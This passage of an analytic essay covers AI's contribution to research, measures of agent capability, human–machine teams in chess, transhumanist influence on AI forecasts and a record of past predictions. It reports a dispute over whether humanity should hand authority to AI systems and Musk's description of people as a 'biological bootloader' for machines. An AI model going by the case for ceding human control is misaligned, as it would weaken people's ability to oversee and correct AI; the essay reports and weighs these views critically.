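The loss would be greatest at the last stage, explanation. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's solution. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He thought an answer would have little direct use, because engineers already know from experience how far they can trust their fluid simulations. Much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn while solving it.

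The machines seem to have made less difference to Navier–Stokes than to spanning trees. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that specialists now widely expected such blowups to exist. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the work himself. People would quite likely have solved the problem eventually, so the machines may have saved years rather than made the solution possible.

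### What the measurements cover

Famous results are a poor sample of research. OpenAI has estimated how well its agents do the everyday tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely by type of task, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored the training of a model, but only 25 per cent when they wrote the code that runs a finished model for its users.

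These are estimates, and it is hard to tell whether they are too high or too low. In its earlier study, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the cases where the system couldn't tell. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. It rises without any improvement in the agents if researchers stop assigning jobs that usually fail, and it understates progress if they assign harder jobs as the agents improve.

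In a small example from the same study, AI agents sped up some researchers' work by taking over part of other people's jobs. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. On a newer and harder set of tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would reach

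27 × 2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 270 hours

or nearly seven working weeks. After two years it would be longer than a working year.

A long task isn't necessarily a deep one, though. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand would take a person days, and computers could do it in the 1950s. Einstein's thought about the falling man may have taken a few seconds. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, so the trend is better evidence about carrying out research than about finding ideas.

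None of these figures measures how well agents choose tasks, because a person chooses the task before the agent starts. Suppose that only 5 in every 100 possible experiments are worth doing, but that half of the experiments an experienced researcher chooses are. If agents complete 46 per cent of the experiments she assigns, 100 assignments produce 23 useful results. An agent that picked 100 experiments at random and completed them all would produce only 5, despite its perfect success rate. An agent that chose its own tasks could also raise its success rate by choosing easy ones.

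OpenAI divides research into deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. In its September study, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That could mean that agents plan badly or that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people "central to AI development".

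### What happened to the chess teams

Buckmaster compared his experience to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. The years after that match are probably a better guide than the match itself to how people and computers work together. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, with both players using computers. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. The machines caught tactical mistakes for both men, and Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

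In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at knowing which program to trust in each position and what to have it examine further. For several years people cited their win as proof that a person working with a machine would always beat a machine alone.

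That advantage faded as chess programs improved. Today even the world champion would usually make a leading program play worse by overruling it. In correspondence chess, where the main international federation allows players to use computers, nearly all games at the top level end in draws.

A person who overrules a machine's bad moves can go from helping to harming as the machine improves, even if her own judgment gets no worse. Suppose she notices half of the machine's bad moves and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its good ones. If 20 of every 200 moves are bad, she corrects 10 and spoils about 2. If the machine improves until only 2 of every 200 are bad, she corrects 1 and still spoils about 2, so the team is now weaker than the machine alone.

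Parts of research resemble chess in this respect. When the goal is fixed and a computer can check the result, as in proving a stated theorem, joint work between people and machines may well be a temporary stage. But researchers can often pursue several ideas at once, while a chess player must choose one move. A mathematician's bad suggestion wastes only the time that AI agents spend on it. People could therefore remain useful even after their ideas become worse than the machine's on average, provided that they sometimes think of something the machine would not. Researchers also have to decide what counts as success, which the rules of chess settle in advance.

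In the León match, the computers helped the weaker player more, which is also a reason to be careful with a claim by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz. He said that AI could give us 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. According to Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, he pictured physicists' talent as a bell curve that AI would shift upwards. If an Einstein is six standard deviations above average, about one person in a billion qualifies, and raising everyone by 1.75 standard deviations would bring about 10,000 times as many people to that level. But this assumes that AI helps the best physicists as much as it helps the rest.

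### The case for a lasting human role

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), who work mainly in cosmology and AI, make one of the better arguments that people will stay necessary. They use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term "adjacent possible" for everything already within reach of existing knowledge, such as combining two known methods or applying one to new data. They think that AI is superb at exploring this territory, but that the best human scientists create new territory by noticing that nobody has asked the important question yet, or by changing the terms in which a field describes its problems.

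Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, made a similar case in reply to Schwartz. He said that asking questions was the essence of being a good physicist and so far entirely a human domain, because language models give the consensus answer. The results of 2026 mostly fit this view. Machines solved problems that people had identified, and for Navier–Stokes they extended a strategy from a doctoral dissertation.

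But machines may later acquire a skill they lack now. Ginsberg himself predicted at the same event that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade, and so did Schwartz. Jimenez and colleagues describe framing questions as "deeply human", but they don't identify anything that would stop a machine from learning to do it. They also concede that the overwhelming majority of papers may lie in the adjacent possible. In that case, most working scientists could lose their present role even if the argument is right about the best ones.

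It is also unclear where the best scientists would come from. Martínez-Zoroa developed his method as a student, working on a problem that machines might now finish before a student could learn the subject. Jimenez and colleagues worry that people who hand difficult thinking over to AI will lose the patience and tolerance of uncertainty that original ideas require. Collaboration between scientists and machines could then end because people got worse at their part, even if machines never became able to generate good questions.

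Another argument for a lasting human role is that people have to decide what they want to know and which risks they will accept, and someone has to answer for the consequences. However capable machines become, people would lose this role only by giving it up. But if people only state what they want and machines do the rest, the people are clients of science, like a patient who wants a cure, rather than scientists. They could keep a larger role by requiring a qualified person to approve every experiment on human volunteers, just as they could require a grandmaster to approve every move of a chess program. Whether the approval improved the science would depend on how often that person was right to refuse.

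## How transhumanist ideas shape forecasts and public debate

How large a role people keep in science will depend partly on what the people building AI want, and several of them have drawn on transhumanist ideas. Critics suspect that these ideas also explain why they expect machines to surpass Einstein. Transhumanists could have encouraged that expectation through their view of intelligence, their confidence that superintelligence is coming, their belief that the stakes are enormous, and their ties to the people who founded and funded AI companies. The evidence for some of these influences is much stronger than for others.

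### From chip prices to a date

Yudkowsky ranks every mind on a single scale, with Einstein barely above the village idiot. In *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a sceptical talk from 2016, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski sums up the premise by saying that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people, or sixty thousand times as smart. Both comparisons make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

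Kurzweil got his dates from a ladder of this kind. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that a human brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020 and 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second by the mid-2040s. That is about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's machines would perform

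(10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>3</sup>) × 10<sup>26</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second

If each human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, ten billion brains perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The new machines would have a billion times that computing power, which is why Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045.

This calculation covers only hardware. A computer can be a billion times as fast as every brain on Earth and still discover nothing if nobody knows what software to run on it. Kurzweil knew this, and expected scientists to learn the brain's methods by scanning it in detail. But he got the date by treating calculations per second as a measure of progress toward Einstein's ability and beyond it.

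There is much less evidence that today's forecasters got the idea of ranking intelligence on a single scale from transhumanists. Medieval scholars ranked all living things in a "great chain of being", and psychologists have ranked people by general ability since 1904. When Amodei compares models with school pupils and then doctoral students, he uses a ranking familiar to anyone who has been to school. Pachocki, who also expects very capable machines, denies that their intelligence is directly comparable with ours.

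### Inevitability and high stakes

AI companies often justify their haste by arguing that a rival will build superintelligence if they don't. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, objects that this assumes superintelligence is inevitable. The argument had appeared in the transhumanist tradition by 1993, when Vinge wrote that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

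People in Silicon Valley could have learned the same attitude elsewhere, though. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a broad belief that technology drives social change and solves problems better than anything else. It lists transhumanism as one expression of this belief, alongside the "Californian Ideology", which combines free-market politics with faith that technology can liberate individuals.

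The executives don't always act as if the future were fixed, either. In September 2026 Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down, which would make little sense if nothing could change the pace. Wright reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the idea of slowing down.

The stakes in transhumanist writing are extremely high in both directions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that preventing AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone if companies build it under anything like present conditions. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If an action raised the chance of such a future by only one in a trillion trillion, its expected benefit would be

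10<sup>58</sup> × 10<sup>−24</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> lives

Numbers like these can make almost any effort to influence AI look worthwhile. They are a reason to take a forecast of superintelligence seriously, but they don't justify an earlier date, because they don't make superintelligence any more likely. Brennan adds in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, so they aren't relying on tiny probabilities.

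When the stakes are this high, hope might still distort the predicted dates. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that some of her colleagues expected mind uploading to become possible around the time they turned 70. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and didn't find it. They did find that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and that experts' dates were much like non-experts'. These findings suggest that most of the dates were guesses, but not that a longing for immortality produced them.

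### Founders and funders

The movement's best-documented influence is through its ties to AI companies. In 2010 Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, names another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study threats to humanity's survival. Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Google's co-founder Larry Page personally hired Kurzweil.

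Altman has put his own money into transhumanist projects. Truthdig reports that he signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains in the hope of uploading them, and gave $180 million to a company that tries to prolong life. In a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, he expected humans to be the first species to design their own descendants. In 2023 he credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

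Altman was there, so this is strong evidence that the tradition helped create leading AI companies. It is weaker evidence about why they continue. Torres accepts that profit also drives Microsoft and Google, and a company with paying customers would want better programming agents even if none of its staff had heard of transhumanism. Nobody seems to have checked whether transhumanists inside these companies forecast earlier dates than colleagues who see the same results.

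### Musk and the bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. In August 2014, Elon Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he had come to describe the outcome he once warned about as a kind of success, though he still had concerns about safety.

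Many readers thought Musk wanted machines to replace people, though he didn't say what should happen to people once they had served as the bootloader. Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post along with reactions from the AI critic Gary Marcus and from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who both read it that way. This reading is natural because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the operating system is running. But Musk has also backed technology to connect brains with computers so that people can keep up, which belongs to the enhancement strand of transhumanism.

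The post is good evidence that one of the most powerful people in AI measures success partly by what happens to superintelligence, as Moravec did when he called machines our descendants. It isn't a forecast, because it gives no date and names no ability that machines will have.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Seven weeks later a dispute broke out over how much people should leave to superintelligent machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They reason, as in the case for self-driving cars, that once a machine is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to insist on staying in control.

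Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already objected to any "handover" of society, in comments prompted by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also collected several of Amodei's past remarks. In 2024, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day lead laboratories and give orders to the people in them, and in February 2026 he said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

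Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. Axios stood by its story. Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

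His distinction is clear at the extremes but less clear in science. Designing a cancer drug is a task, while deciding whether a country should spend its research money on cancer or malaria is closer to governing. If AI systems led most laboratories, they would make many decisions like the second one, even though no one had voted to let them.

The dispute is weaker evidence of transhumanist influence than it may seem, because someone who finds the idea of posthumans repulsive could still want the safer driver or the better doctor. The strongest hint of influence is a slide about Anthropic's vision for the world, which emerged in a court case and describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The language is transhumanist, but this is one slide from several years ago, and nobody has shown that it guided the company.

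### The critics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published the best-known critique in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that a singularity will transform the world
- cosmism, which hopes to spread new kinds of mind through space
- rationalism, the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
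- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for ways to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, argues that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". It also argues that this tradition's discriminatory attitudes survive among people who build AGI, for instance in an obsession with IQ.

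The early history supports Gebru and Torres. Haldane's imagined future relied on selective breeding, and Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society when the word "transhumanism" was new. The link from Huxley to a programmer who joined an AI company last year is much weaker. Gebru and Torres themselves accept that not everyone trying to build AGI shares these views, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

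Gebru and Torres also raise a serious objection that doesn't depend on the history of transhumanism. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, as biologists test AlphaFold's predictions against protein shapes measured in the laboratory. But if a company says its system will do everything, nobody can list what to test, so Gebru and Torres consider such systems unsafe by design.

Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out assumptions that opponents in Silicon Valley share. Andreessen wants to build AI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants to stop, yet both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the acronym's seven ideas as if they held them all. Some effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but reject transhumanism.

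The science writer Adam Becker focuses on whether the predictions are plausible. Grossman (2025), reviewing Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, says Becker expects the exponential growth in computing power to end, as all such trends do. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's calculation, which needs 33 doublings in a row. Becker also thinks AGI is a long way off, partly because we understand so little about how the brain works. That reason now looks weaker, because machines have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics without anyone first working out how mathematicians' brains solve them. A reviewer quoted by Book Marks (*More Everything Forever*) complains that most technologists are less blinkered than Becker sometimes suggests.

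In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found a religious pattern in the work of Moravec, Kurzweil and others. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected a new one, where the saved would live in purified bodies. Geraci's futurists are troubled by the limits of the body and expect a world of machine intelligence, where people will live on as software. The resemblance helps explain why these ideas move people so deeply, but it doesn't show that the predictions are false. Religious groups often choose a later date when a predicted one passes, while Hassabis and other forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier because of what AI systems can do.

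In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". She recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system with no empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster, and she fears that the word teaches people to think less of themselves. Her objection doesn't count against the forecast that machines will find better theories than Einstein, since a theory doesn't become less accurate because its inventor feels nothing. It has more force against Musk's remark that humanity is a bootloader. That remark sounds reasonable only if we believe that machines are better than people, which doesn't follow from their doing better physics.

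### Where an idea comes from

The usual reply to these critics is that an idea can be true wherever it comes from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. Chemists accept the ring, whatever its origin, because they have plenty of evidence for it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion likewise succeeds or fails on its premises. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to their own case, arguing that their talk of secular prophecy also has religious roots. If such roots discredited an argument, they would discredit both the critics' case and the forecasters', so they can't show which side is right.

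The reply is a better defense of arguments than of hunches. If an executive gives reasons, we can examine them, but if he says only that he has a feeling about 2028, we have to rely on his judgment, and then his hopes and what he owns matter.

Many people also take superhuman machines seriously without wanting a posthuman future. Microsoft set up a team to build superintelligence in 2025, and in September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. THE Journal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The draft rejects only one strand of transhumanism, the idea that machines should succeed humanity, and a transhumanist like Huxley could have accepted it.

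A clearer example is Steve Bannon, the American political strategist, who campaigns against transhumanism. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely. His support for a ban suggests that he thinks superintelligence is possible.

### Who was right about the dates

If transhumanist values distorted forecasts, people who hold them should have forecast less accurately than people who don't. The record of forecasts goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published predictions for the next ten years. The table compares one of their predictions with some later forecasts.

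| Forecast | Predicted date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer becomes world chess champion | by 1968 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | probably before 2001 | not yet |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the best chess player | by 2000 | 1997 |
| Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, 1997: a computer beats people at Go | perhaps in 100 years | 2016 |
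| Metaculus, a forecasting site, July 2026: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | the 2040s | November 2026 |

Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The earliest reasonable candidate is from 1996, when a program proved a conjecture about logic that had been open since the 1930s, though people had discovered the conjecture, not the program. Neither man was a transhumanist. They had written some of the first programs that could prove theorems, and they expected further advances to follow quickly.

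Kurzweil has rated his overall record higher than other people have. In 2010 he judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 (86 per cent) correct or essentially correct. Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute and had no reason to be hostile, later asked volunteers to assess a similar list, and they judged fewer than half of the predictions true. A second group judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 false. Kurzweil tended to be right about what computers would be able to do, but he expected people to change how they used them sooner than they did. For example, he predicted that people would dictate most of their text by 2009.

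*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes that Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil all expected AI to overtake people early in this century. Most of these forecasts are still open. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if AI overtook people before 2005 or after 2030, and Bostrom argued in 1998 for a date before about 2033. Both forecasts seemed far-fetched to many people at the time but no longer do.

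Yudkowsky's forecasts have been wrong in both directions, though his values didn't change between the two described here. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* mentions that he once expected the singularity in 2025, which was too early. In early 2022, he gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did reach it by then, so his estimate was too low, though it was higher than most. In a 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance at about 9 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other kinds of question, put it at about 2 per cent.

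The Riemann forecasts missed by even more. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, at least 13 years away, when it was four months away. Mowshowitz points out that many people don't update their old entries, so the forecast may have lagged behind what they thought. But Claude did no better when asked, shortly before the announcement, for the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05 per cent and said that anything above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated. Within a week of the proof, bettors had raised the odds that another famous problem, P versus NP, would be settled before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction.

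Most of these forecasters never stated their views on transhumanism, so the comparison can't be exact. It is also unfair to people who gave dates, because critics could check hundreds of Kurzweil's predictions, while Becker's "a long way off" can't be marked wrong in any particular year. Still, on the available record, forecasters' values have been a poor guide to their accuracy. Enthusiasts of the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early, whether or not they hoped for greater minds. More recently, cautious forecasters have been too late on games and mathematics. Musk was still too early in 2024, when he predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. The following March, OpenAI's agents failed at most of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

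The subject of a prediction seems to matter more. The dates forecast for solving problems with a definite answer have recently been too late, while those for changes in daily life have often been too early. Discovering a new theory involves both, because a machine might think of it quickly but people would still have to test it and learn to use it.

Even an accurate forecast of when machines will master a skill can mislead people about what else those machines will be able to do. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. He assumed that a machine with one of the highest human skills would have the others too. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 18 years later, but it could only play chess.
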